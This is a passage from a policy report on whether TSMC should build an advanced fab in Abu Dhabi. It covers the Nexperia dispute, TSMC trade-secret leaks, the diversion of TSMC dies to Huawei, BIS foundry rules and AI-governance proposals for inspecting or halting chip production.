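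China responded by blocking exports of finished chips from Dongguan on 4 October, before the Dutch government had publicly announced its order. Honda soon had to stop making some models, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies that rushed to find alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In late October, the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan for packaging, complaining that the Chinese unit ignored its instructions. Europe had too little capacity to package the wafers itself.

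Donald Trump and Xi Jinping defused the crisis at their meeting on 30 October. China began to allow exports again, the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order as a "show of goodwill". The companies' dispute continued, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld Zhang's suspension and ordered a formal investigation. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and it saw signs that the company's director had changed strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues.

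In early November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims from Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times (2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

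The court-appointed managers are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. The managers deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

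### From simple chips to advanced ones

China stopped exports from Dongguan with just a customs order, issued four days after the Dutch minister acted. A customs order would also be enough to stop exports of 3-nanometre dies, because even an advanced fab has to ship its products through the host's airports. The host can stop those shipments long before a lack of spare parts stops the machines. Washington's means of control take months or years to have full effect, unless ASML disables the EUV machines.

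Nexperia's head office also found that legal control of the company did not give it control of its plant in China. Dutch judges could suspend the chief executive, but they could not make managers in Dongguan obey his replacement. TSMC would be in a better position in Abu Dhabi if its own staff ran the site, as they do in Nanjing. But they would still live under Emirati law, and an Emirati part-owner would divide their loyalties further.

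Simple chips are much easier to replace than advanced ones. Several Chinese foundries can make wafers for diodes, so the Dongguan plant could look for new suppliers when the European wafers stopped. An advanced fab cut off by TSMC could not find another source of EUV parts or process support, so its host country would have less to gain by taking it over. Customers would suffer more, though, because Nvidia could not easily move its orders to another plant, whereas carmakers could test and approve another company's diodes within weeks or months.

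China had leverage over the carmakers because it hosted the last step of production. A Gulf fab without advanced packaging would host an earlier step, so Abu Dhabi could withhold dies but not finish them into accelerators. The Dutch were in the same position when they had wafers in Europe but too few packaging lines. They could hurt the other side by stopping shipments but couldn't supply their own customers.

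## How chip secrets and chips leaked from Taiwan

The best-documented leaks from TSMC started in Taiwan, and none required a foreign plant. A Chinese competitor hired TSMC's engineers, a salesman at a Japanese supplier persuaded old colleagues to open confidential files, and a Chinese customer ordered dies that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. American officials who opposed a plant in the Emirates feared that its staff would learn TSMC's process and take it out of Washington's control.

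### TSMC against SMIC

Richard Chang founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000, the year TSMC bought the smaller Taiwanese foundry he had been running. He staffed the new company largely from Taiwan. In December 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in a federal court in California, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees, asked some of them to bring trade secrets, and infringed TSMC's patents. TSMC had no fab in mainland China until 2004, so SMIC could not have hired those employees from one.

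The companies settled in January 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company licensed its patents to the other until the end of 2010. In August 2006 TSMC sued again, this time in a California state court, because it believed SMIC was still using its secrets, including in a 130-nanometre process. SMIC denied this and sued in Beijing, where the court rejected its case in 2009.

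That November a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets. The companies settled within days, before the jury could set damages. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8% of its shares, with an option to buy 2% more, and Chang resigned.

The jury's verdict is strong evidence that SMIC took TSMC's secrets for its older processes. But the lawsuits lasted almost six years, and SMIC kept its fabs and its engineers throughout. TSMC could sue in California because SMIC did business there, but not every company that might hire a fab's former staff would do business there.

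SMIC's later progress owes a lot to Liang Mong-song, who had been a senior research director at TSMC. He left in 2009 and went on to work for Samsung, until TSMC obtained a Taiwanese court order that kept him away from the company until the end of 2015. SMIC made him joint chief executive in October 2017, when it was still having trouble with its 28-nanometre process. It began volume production at 14 nanometres two years later. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years. (He stayed in the end.)

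TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and another in a Huawei phone in 2023. It described the earlier chip as a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. No court has found that SMIC stole that process, and Liang can't have taken it with him, because TSMC's newest process in volume production when he left was 40 nanometres. He brought experience of developing new processes, and an employer can legally hire someone for such experience once any ban on working for competitors expires.

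A fab in Abu Dhabi would train many people to run a production line, like the engineers SMIC hired in its first years, but few people like Liang, because TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan. SMIC needed production engineers first and process developers later.

### The Tokyo Electron case

Chen Li-ming worked on yields at a TSMC fab before he moved to a marketing job at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines that supplies TSMC. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, from mid-2023 he met three former colleagues in restaurants and private homes, asked them to log in to TSMC's database remotely, and had their screens photographed with a phone. He collected more than ten documents containing trade secrets, some about the 2-nanometre process. He also asked another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, for information on processes below 14 nanometres and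 the gases, chemicals and machines they use.

TSMC noticed unusual activity in its files in the summer of 2025 and went to the authorities. In August prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming and two TSMC engineers, and later they charged Chen Wei-chieh, Tokyo Electron's subsidiary and one of its employees. They used the National Security Act, which since 2022 has carried special penalties for stealing key national technologies. These technologies include chip processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* reports that the court's judgment on 27 April 2026 was the first under the revised law.

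| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron employee who destroyed evidence | 10 months, suspended for three years |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Chen Li-ming's employer | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) |

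The Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, which made the sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Lu had admitted her part and also had to pay money to the treasury (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026).

The court found that Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to supply TSMC, mainly to do better in his own job (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company as an organisation was involved. On this evidence, the direct harm to Taiwan's security was probably small, because the secrets went to a supplier that is based in a friendly country and wanted to sell TSMC better machines.

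The way the secrets were stolen is more worrying than the motive. TSMC's computers can record who opens a file, but not whether someone is photographing the screen with a phone. The theft began about two years before TSMC discovered it, and a buyer working for China could have used the same friendships to get the secrets. Engineers from equipment suppliers also work inside every advanced fab, and a plant in the Gulf would depend on them even more than one in Taiwan.

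In a similar case, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China's benefit (James 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). They link the case to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials, and say that it grew out of an investigation into a spy network with ties to the Chinese military. If a court accepts these allegations, the case will be a much closer match for what American officials feared in the Gulf.

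### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the American government and stopped supplying the customer that had ordered the design, Sophgo, a Chinese company linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the trade blacklist in January 2025.

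The main account from Congress is a letter from John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar wrote that Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

BIS describes the weaknesses in customer screening in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the regulation it issued in response to such schemes. TSMC hasn't publicly explained which checks it made on Sophgo, but the general sequence of events is clear.

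1. **The customer describes its own chip.** Whether a chip needs an American licence depends on its computing power, which a foundry can't measure from the outside. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and judging performance from the file is difficult anyway.
2. **The foundry looks for warning signs.** In October 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the legal limit, and a customer could order a die just below 50 billion.
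3. **The dies leave before anyone adds the memory.** If another company does the packaging, the foundry never sees the finished accelerator, and the customer can have dies and memory combined into something that it could not have ordered openly.
4. **The customer hands the dies to someone else.** The foundry compares its customer's name with the American blacklist, but the real buyer's name isn't on the order.
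5. **Nobody follows the dies afterwards.** In Huawei's case the discovery depended on a laboratory getting hold of a processor and cutting it open.

Sophgo designed its own AI processors, so an order for a large die was plausible. But few companies order dies of that size, and TSMC could have asked more questions about where the finished products were going.

A foundry in Abu Dhabi could make all of these mistakes. TSMC takes orders and vets customers centrally, so a front company that fooled its compliance staff could have dies made at any of its fabs.

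### How many dies?

Estimates of the number of dies range from about two million to almost three million. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than two million, all of which Huawei now had. SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND almost three million. Moolenaar writes only of "millions". He takes both that figure and his estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million from SemiAnalysis, so his letter doesn't independently confirm either.

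The difference is easier to understand with a rough calculation from that $500 million.

1. **Wafers.** CSET estimated in 2020 that a 7-nanometre wafer sold for about $9,350. At that price, Sophgo bought about 53,000.
2. **Candidate dies.** The Ascend 910B die reportedly measures about 665 square millimetres. With the formula used earlier for the Emirati plant, a wafer holds about 80 of them, so 53,000 wafers hold roughly 4.3 million.
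3. **Working dies.** Two million dies would mean a yield of about 47%, and 2.9 million a yield of about 67%.

Both yields are plausible for such a large die, particularly as a designer can switch off a few faulty cores and still sell the chip. The wafer price also matters. At $12,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy only about 3.4 million candidate dies, and getting 2.9 million working dies from them would require an unusually good yield of 87%. Allen's figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the others.

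Huawei's newer processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million processors, and 2.9 million for 1.45 million. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, the dies from Taiwan equaled five to seven years of production, although Huawei still had to obtain enough memory for them.

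Two million dies is more than ten times the roughly 188,000 that an Emirati plant would lose in a year if 2% of its output went missing. Front companies that place large orders therefore deserve at least as much attention as thieves inside the plant.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended controls to all foundries with the foundry due diligence rule. Under this rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, wherever the foundry sends it. The rule also covers transfers within a single country, so it would apply to a die that a fab in Abu Dhabi sold to a buyer in the same city.

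A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Other designers can count as "authorized" for a time if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or a favoured country, have no Chinese parent, and let the foundry report their details and orders to BIS every quarter.
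- **Packaging by the foundry itself.** If the foundry packages the chip outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, it can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without high-bandwidth memory.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** BIS named 24, including Amkor and Samsung, which can give the same certificate.

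BIS chose the node and the transistor count because foundries and packagers can check them without trusting the customer. The count is the area of the die multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million, so a die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 330 square millimetres. By this method the Ascend die counts as about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have become a trusted designer either, so its order would have needed a licence.

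BIS accidentally created a gap in the foundry rule in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule presumed that the chips were restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argued in July 2026 that the foundry rule didn't work without that requirement, and that foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Moolenaar, a Republican, asked BIS in August to confirm that the requirement still applied, but he believed that TSMC and the other foundries had been following it anyway. Neither pointed to a specific new diversion from a foundry.

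BIS closed the gap with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and creates a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries, covering advanced AI chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. It also leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The rule also requires a licence for AI chips going to the Emirates, with an exception for approved recipients, so this control no longer depends on the repealed rule.

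TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Business Times' *TSMC reportedly tightens China AI chip curbs*. Until then, TSMC could approve certain Chinese designs based on their computing power and other technical features, and a source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to its 7-nanometre process. In new guidance, TSMC asks staff to look more closely at a customer's owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, even when the order comes through an intermediary in Europe or the United States.

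These checks would make Sophgo's scheme much harder to repeat under its own name, but a front company with hidden Chinese owners and an address in a favoured country is harder to catch. The Emirates have been one of those countries since July 2026, so under the published criteria an Emirati chip designer with no declared Chinese parent could become authorized. In April BIS (2026) extended the deadline to the end of the year for such designers to apply for full approval. After that, a new applicant can count as authorized for 180 days. A wafer takes about three months to make, so a dishonest company could receive at least one batch before BIS finished vetting it.

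### The penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. Moolenaar still called it "potential" in August 2026, and BIS had not announced a penalty by early December.

The reported sum is consistent with the law. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, reports that the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, which is $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials paid $252 million for sending machines worth about $126 million to SMIC without licences. BIS can impose such a penalty even on a company that didn't know where its goods were going, though ignorance usually counts in the company's favour.

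Paying $1 billion would hardly affect TSMC, since that is about two days of sales at its current revenue. It has much more reason to fear losing access to American tools, but Washington could not take those away without also cutting off the supply of chips to Nvidia and Apple.

### How much risk does another site add?

Opponents of a foreign plant can't claim that the secrets are safe as long as TSMC stays in Taiwan, because these leaks came from there. But the leaks don't show that a plant abroad adds no risk. For most of this period, nearly all the people and files worth targeting were in Taiwan, so most leaks would have started there even if foreign sites had been much less secure.

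Suppose 5% of the time that TSMC's staff spent with access to valuable process information was at foreign plants. Suppose also that there were four independent leaks of know-how: the two over which TSMC sued SMIC, the Tokyo Electron theft, and the theft alleged in July 2026. If a person abroad was *r* times as likely to leak as a person in Taiwan, the foreign share of leaks would be 0.05*r* / (0.95 + 0.05*r*). The table shows how often all four would still come from Taiwan.

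| Leak rate per person abroad, compared with Taiwan | Expected foreign share of leaks | Chance that all four start in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 81% |
| Three times as high | 14% | 56% |
| Ten times as high | 34% | 18% |

Even if staff abroad were three times as likely to leak, a record like TSMC's would still have a better than even chance of occurring. The 5% figure is a guess, and SMIC's two cases were closely connected, so the evidence is even weaker.

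There is better evidence that a site in another country can open a new route for machines. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, Applied Materials shipped partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them and sent them on to SMIC. The company apparently believed that the work in South Korea made them foreign goods that American controls didn't cover. BIS rejected this, and described internal messages showing that the company was in a hurry to get the Korean route working and worried about losing SMIC to competitors. South Korea is a close American ally with a mature chip industry, but the site there still mattered because it gave the company a legal argument for the shipments and a place to do the work that the argument depended on.

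Building a plant abroad also changes who investigates thefts. In the Tokyo Electron case, the suspects, the computers and the victim were all in Taiwan, and prosecutors filed the first charges within weeks of learning about the theft. If engineers in Abu Dhabi photographed secrets on their screens, Emirati police would have to seize the phones, and an Emirati court would decide whether to extradite anyone. Taiwan and the United States could still prosecute people who later came within their reach, but some would go home to a third country.

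A plant in Abu Dhabi should be compared with the same plant in Tainan or Phoenix, because TSMC will train thousands of new people wherever it builds. The added risk is the difference between those sites, less whatever the older process abroad takes off the value of the secrets. To estimate it, a researcher would need:

- **Access.** The number of people at each site who can open each type of process file, including suppliers' engineers, year by year.
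- **Departures.** How many of them leave, and how many go to work for Chinese chip companies.
- **Incidents.** Every confirmed or suspected leak at each site, including those that the company dealt with quietly.
- **Detection.** How often each site would catch a thief. TSMC could measure this by staging the same mock theft in Taiwan, Phoenix and Nanjing.
- **Dies.** How many each site makes, scraps and ships, how many it can't account for, and how many went to customers that later turned out to be fronts.
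- **Benefit to the recipient.** How much sooner a competitor reached a node because of what it received. This is the hardest to measure, as the argument over Liang's role at SMIC shows.

TSMC presumably has most of the first five, and BIS receives part of the customer data in the foundries' quarterly reports. Neither has published figures by site, so a lack of known thefts at a plant is hard to interpret. TSMC's Nanjing plant has operated in China since 2018 with no publicly known theft. But TSMC and the Chinese police are best placed to uncover one, and TSMC might prefer to keep it quiet.

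## Proposals to keep advanced plants few so that AI can be restrained

Some AI governance researchers would object to a fab in Abu Dhabi even if nobody ever stole chips or manufacturing secrets from it. They think governments may one day want to slow or stop the development of AI, and that this will be far easier if a few factories in a few countries still make all the advanced chips. Each new host country adds a government that could refuse to take part.

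### The case for keeping fabs few

Barnett (2026) makes this argument in the most detail in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect AI much smarter than people to end in catastrophe unless governments halt its development in time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed an "Off Switch" consisting of the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments jointly stop AI development if they chose to. *The Closing Window* examines which events would prevent governments from building this switch.

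Under his plan, governments would have to step in before a model is trained, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators but a small cluster can run the finished model. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip from the factory to one of those centres.

Chips that companies have bought are already hard to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. That leaves 4.5 million untraced. The hypothetical Emirati plant described earlier would make enough dies for slightly more chips than that in a year.

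Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track when only a few places make them. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants export controls to protect it. At a minimum, he argues, governments should let chipmaking equipment spread only to "jurisdictions likely to comply with some future verification regime". Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, and he expects the spread to be hard to reverse, so he recommends acting early.

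Even a small leak of dies could matter under such a regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some near-leading models used in 2025. The paper estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach that limit, which is about 11,700 days of work for one chip. The Emirati plant could supply dies for about 12,800 accelerators a day. Even if each were no faster than an H100, one day's output could reach the limit in less than a day. If one die in a thousand went missing over a year, that would be enough for about 4,700 accelerators, which could reach the limit in two and a half days.

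However, keeping fabs few would give governments some years to negotiate but not lasting control. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, it would fall 27-fold in the three years a quickly built fab needs to reach full production. Older chips from more countries would then be good enough to train dangerous models.

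### What inspectors would do at a fab

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list five measures for chip factories and rate how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that real use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

| Measure | How it would work | Readiness |
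|---|---|---|
| Detecting new fabs | Watch industrial construction for signs of an advanced plant | High |
| Controlling tools and materials | Restrict EUV machines, silicon wafers and other inputs | Medium |
| Inspecting fabs | Check that a plant keeps to a production cap or makes only authorised designs | Medium |
| Verified shutdown | Confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a plant has stopped | High |
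| Checking built-in controls | Confirm that new AI chips contain hardware that enforces the rules | Low |

They also outline a worldwide pause in the production of new AI chips, a plan that relies mainly on the fabs. Fabs suit this plan because they are large, expensive and fragile, and rival states could see for themselves whether one was running. They think a pause could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough, and that one country might impose it alone as a last resort.

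Shutting down whole fabs would be a blunt way to restrain AI, because most of their output goes into phones, PCs and other products. Restarting them would also take a long time, as it did at Samsung's Austin plant after a power cut. Production caps would do less damage, but inspectors would have to enter the fabs to enforce them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how those inspectors might count chips and chipmaking machines, look for undeclared machines, check that a plant matches its declared design, and monitor everything that passes through the gates. Cameras and interviews with employees would help show whether a plant was making more than it declared, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

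Chipmaking machines are the easiest things to count, because an EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and only one company supplies them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international register of the tools and components that are critical for advanced chips.

Chip dies are harder to monitor than missiles. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, its inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh any vehicle big enough to hold a missile, and sometimes x-ray it, without ever having to enter the buildings. A die fits in a pocket, so watching the gates of a fab would not be enough.

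An inspector inside a plant would also need to recognise which dies were for AI. Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to tell apart, partly because they have a lot of high-bandwidth memory, but that memory is only added during packaging. In a fab that doesn't package chips, inspectors would have to rely on the size and layout of the dies or on the masks.

Inspectors inside TSMC's plants would see things that the company keeps secret, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. The agreement they propose would depend on the United States and China, with each checking the other's compliance, so some inspectors might well be Chinese. People who want to keep TSMC's process away from SMIC would have good reason to oppose that. Inspectors could count machines and finished dies without access to the recipes, which would reduce the risk but not remove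 it.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

A less drastic proposal would use access to chips as a reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models it on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) exporters supply nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield wants a similar agency to check how countries regulate their most advanced AI systems. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell the best AI chips, or the most advanced equipment for making them, to countries that failed the check.

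Belfield expects this to work because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't protect itself by stockpiling them. The agreement would also need few founding members, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, located in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each item on the nuclear exporters' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

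Belfield names the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that did not yet regulate advanced AI effectively and "could chafe" at limits on their access. He also warns of a "compute haven", a country that would attract AI developers with lax rules. Washington has not followed his approach in the Gulf. The conditions of the Emirates' export upgrade in July 2026 cover diversion, ownership and investment, but do not require the country to regulate AI developers.

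A fab would make an agreement to restrain AI harder to enforce on the host country, because a country that can make chips at home loses less when others stop selling to it. The effect would be small while TSMC owned the plant and packaged the dies in Taiwan, and larger if the host had its own advanced packaging.

The agreement would probably also come too late to guide a decision on Abu Dhabi. The IAEA's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding, and Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. Officials would therefore have to guess how a host would respond to inspections.

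The best evidence of whether a country would accept inspections of its chip plants is how it has dealt with nuclear inspections, and the Emirates have a good record. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, they promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and they run their reactors on imported fuel. Barnett would want something close to this for chips, with the country using them but leaving the sensitive factories to others. Saudi Arabia long resisted making the same promise. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections at only some of its reactors. Israel, where Intel has made chips for decades, never joined the treaty either. Nuclear weapons raise different fears from chips, and Ansari calls the parallel between enrichment technology and advanced lithography imperfect, but countries that have objected to nuclear inspectors may well object to chip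 inspectors too.

### One more TSMC fab in a friendly country

The argument for concentration is hard to apply if TSMC builds a 3-nanometre fab in a friendly country, runs it with the usual machines from ASML and the American toolmakers, and sends the dies to Taiwan for packaging. This adds a site but leaves TSMC with the same suppliers.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration with an index that sums the squares of companies' market shares and equals 10,000 when one company has the whole market. TSMC's 90% of advanced packaging gives 90², or 8,100, and a new TSMC fab would not change that figure. If the index counted host countries instead of companies, it would be 5,800 for TSMC's planned capacity at 2 nanometres and below, with 30% in Arizona and 70% in Taiwan. If a tenth of the total went to a third country and the other two shares shrank in proportion, the index would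 fall to about 4,800.

For most of the measures above, the number of companies matters more than the number of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think the world could halt production because so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers exist. They also think nobody could build a secret fab for leading AI chips today. One more TSMC fab would give inspectors another plant to visit, but it would not change either judgement, because everyone would know where it was and its dies would pass through the same packaging lines.

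Building a plant in a new country would matter mainly because another government would have to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave sovereignty out of their analysis, so their confidence doesn't cover a host that refuses to let inspectors in. If the United States and China had signed an agreement and every existing host had joined, adding a host with an 80% chance of joining would cut the chance of complete coverage from 100% to 80%, however small its plant was.

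After a refusal, suppliers could gradually bring the plant to a halt by withholding parts and engineers, as the pressure on fabs in China suggests. Until then, the plant could keep processing the wafers already inside. In a plant like the hypothetical Emirati one, those wafers would be enough for roughly 1.2 million accelerators, but only if the host also had memory and advanced packaging. These researchers should therefore worry more about a packaging plant in the Gulf than about a fab.

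Barnett's objection is weak for a host like Japan, and his own minimum rule would probably allow the plant at Kumamoto. It is stronger for countries like the Emirates that are not clearly aligned with either the United States or China. He says restraint would be harder in a world with less clearly aligned states, because Washington and Beijing could no longer simply bring their allies along.

Yet their position might also help. An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors whom both trusted, and Chinese inspectors would probably find it easier to work in Abu Dhabi than in Taiwan, whose government has every reason to keep them out. The present concentration of fabs therefore includes a difficult host already. (The IAEA does inspect nuclear sites in Taiwan, even though Taiwan is not a member, so a special arrangement for chips is conceivable.)

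Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, few new countries would host advanced chip plants. Members could usually sell each other AI chips, but transferring chipmaking equipment would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. This stricter rule is meant to guard against a country joining, building up a chip supply chain and then withdrawing. TSMC would therefore need Beijing's consent to equip a fab in Abu Dhabi or Arizona, unless the council decided otherwise. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

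The best time to ask a host country to promise to admit inspectors is before construction of a new fab starts, when the country wants the plant and has little leverage. The IAEA already publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, and TSMC could design a fab in the same way. The host could still break its promise, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns, in connection with shared export controls, that it is difficult to protect an agreement against a country that later decides to do so. Neither Taiwan nor the United States has made such a promise.

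### The danger of relying on Taiwan

Having only a few advanced plants would make AI chips easy to control, but it also leaves the supply vulnerable to disruption. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most production even if no government had decided to slow AI down.

Barnett recognises part of this problem, arguing that a war between the United States and China would end any talks about restraint and could push both to build more powerful AI for military advantage. If such a war stopped the plants in Taiwan, the two countries would still have millions of accelerators and less reason than ever to let each other inspect them. Keeping fabs concentrated in Taiwan therefore keeps restraint possible only while there is peace. Believers in the silicon shield would reply that the concentration helps to keep the peace, but that theory also has weaknesses.

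Protecting chip supplies conflicts less with restraining AI than it seems to, because governments could spread plants over a few countries that would probably accept inspections. Barnett's minimum rule would allow this. Ten TSMC plants in Japan and Arizona would be much harder to cut off than ten in Taiwan, and would add only two governments to any negotiation. Restraint depends less on the number of plants than on the number of countries that can veto inspections, while protection from a blockade depends on how far apart the plants are.

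It is uncertain whether the United States would be a good host by this standard. Barnett expects major powers to find intrusive inspections hardest to accept, especially at military sites. American and Soviet inspectors did visit each other's nuclear sites during and after the Cold War, but Washington has not said that it would let foreign inspectors into TSMC's fabs in Phoenix. Those fabs will make many more advanced chips than any plausible plant in the Gulf, so if Barnett's rule applies to a plant in Abu Dhabi, it should apply to them too.

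### Who gets left out

A rule that keeps advanced fabs in a few countries would favour those that already have them. Belfield expects critics to attack his proposed agreement, as they have the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous technology.

Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*. Early in 2025 they held a two-day workshop in Europe with experts from universities, industry and government. The participants discussed the whole chip supply chain, including pollution and working conditions, and worried about a growing "knowledge divide". They thought that export controls and the high cost of chipmaking shut smaller economies out of decisions about the future of AI. They proposed a balance between local resilience and global cooperation, which the researchers call "strategic interdependence",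 and measures such as public funding for open-source hardware. A single workshop can't show how widely experts share these views, but it does show that some people in the field raise the objection, as well as governments that want fabs.

Ansari reports a related distinction between the "Compute South", countries that have some AI hardware but are in a weaker position to shape AI, and the "Compute Desert", countries that have almost none. A gigafab in Abu Dhabi would do little for either, because the Emirates are rich and a plant owned by TSMC would make chips for American designers. A poor country would gain more from cheap access to computing power and from training for its engineers.

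Researchers who want to keep fabs few still offer other countries some access to computing power. Scher and colleagues would let member countries buy AI chips freely for use under supervision. Barnett wants small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. Renting is a reasonable way to provide access, but it does less for independence, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer much faster than a fab would deteriorate without its suppliers' support.

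A stronger objection is that such rules would be made unfairly. The countries that already host fabs would decide who was "likely to comply", and they would have a commercial interest in approving few others. A published test would reduce the problem. For example, any country might qualify by accepting the same inspections as the existing hosts, but so far those hosts have accepted none.

### Could a rejected host turn to China?

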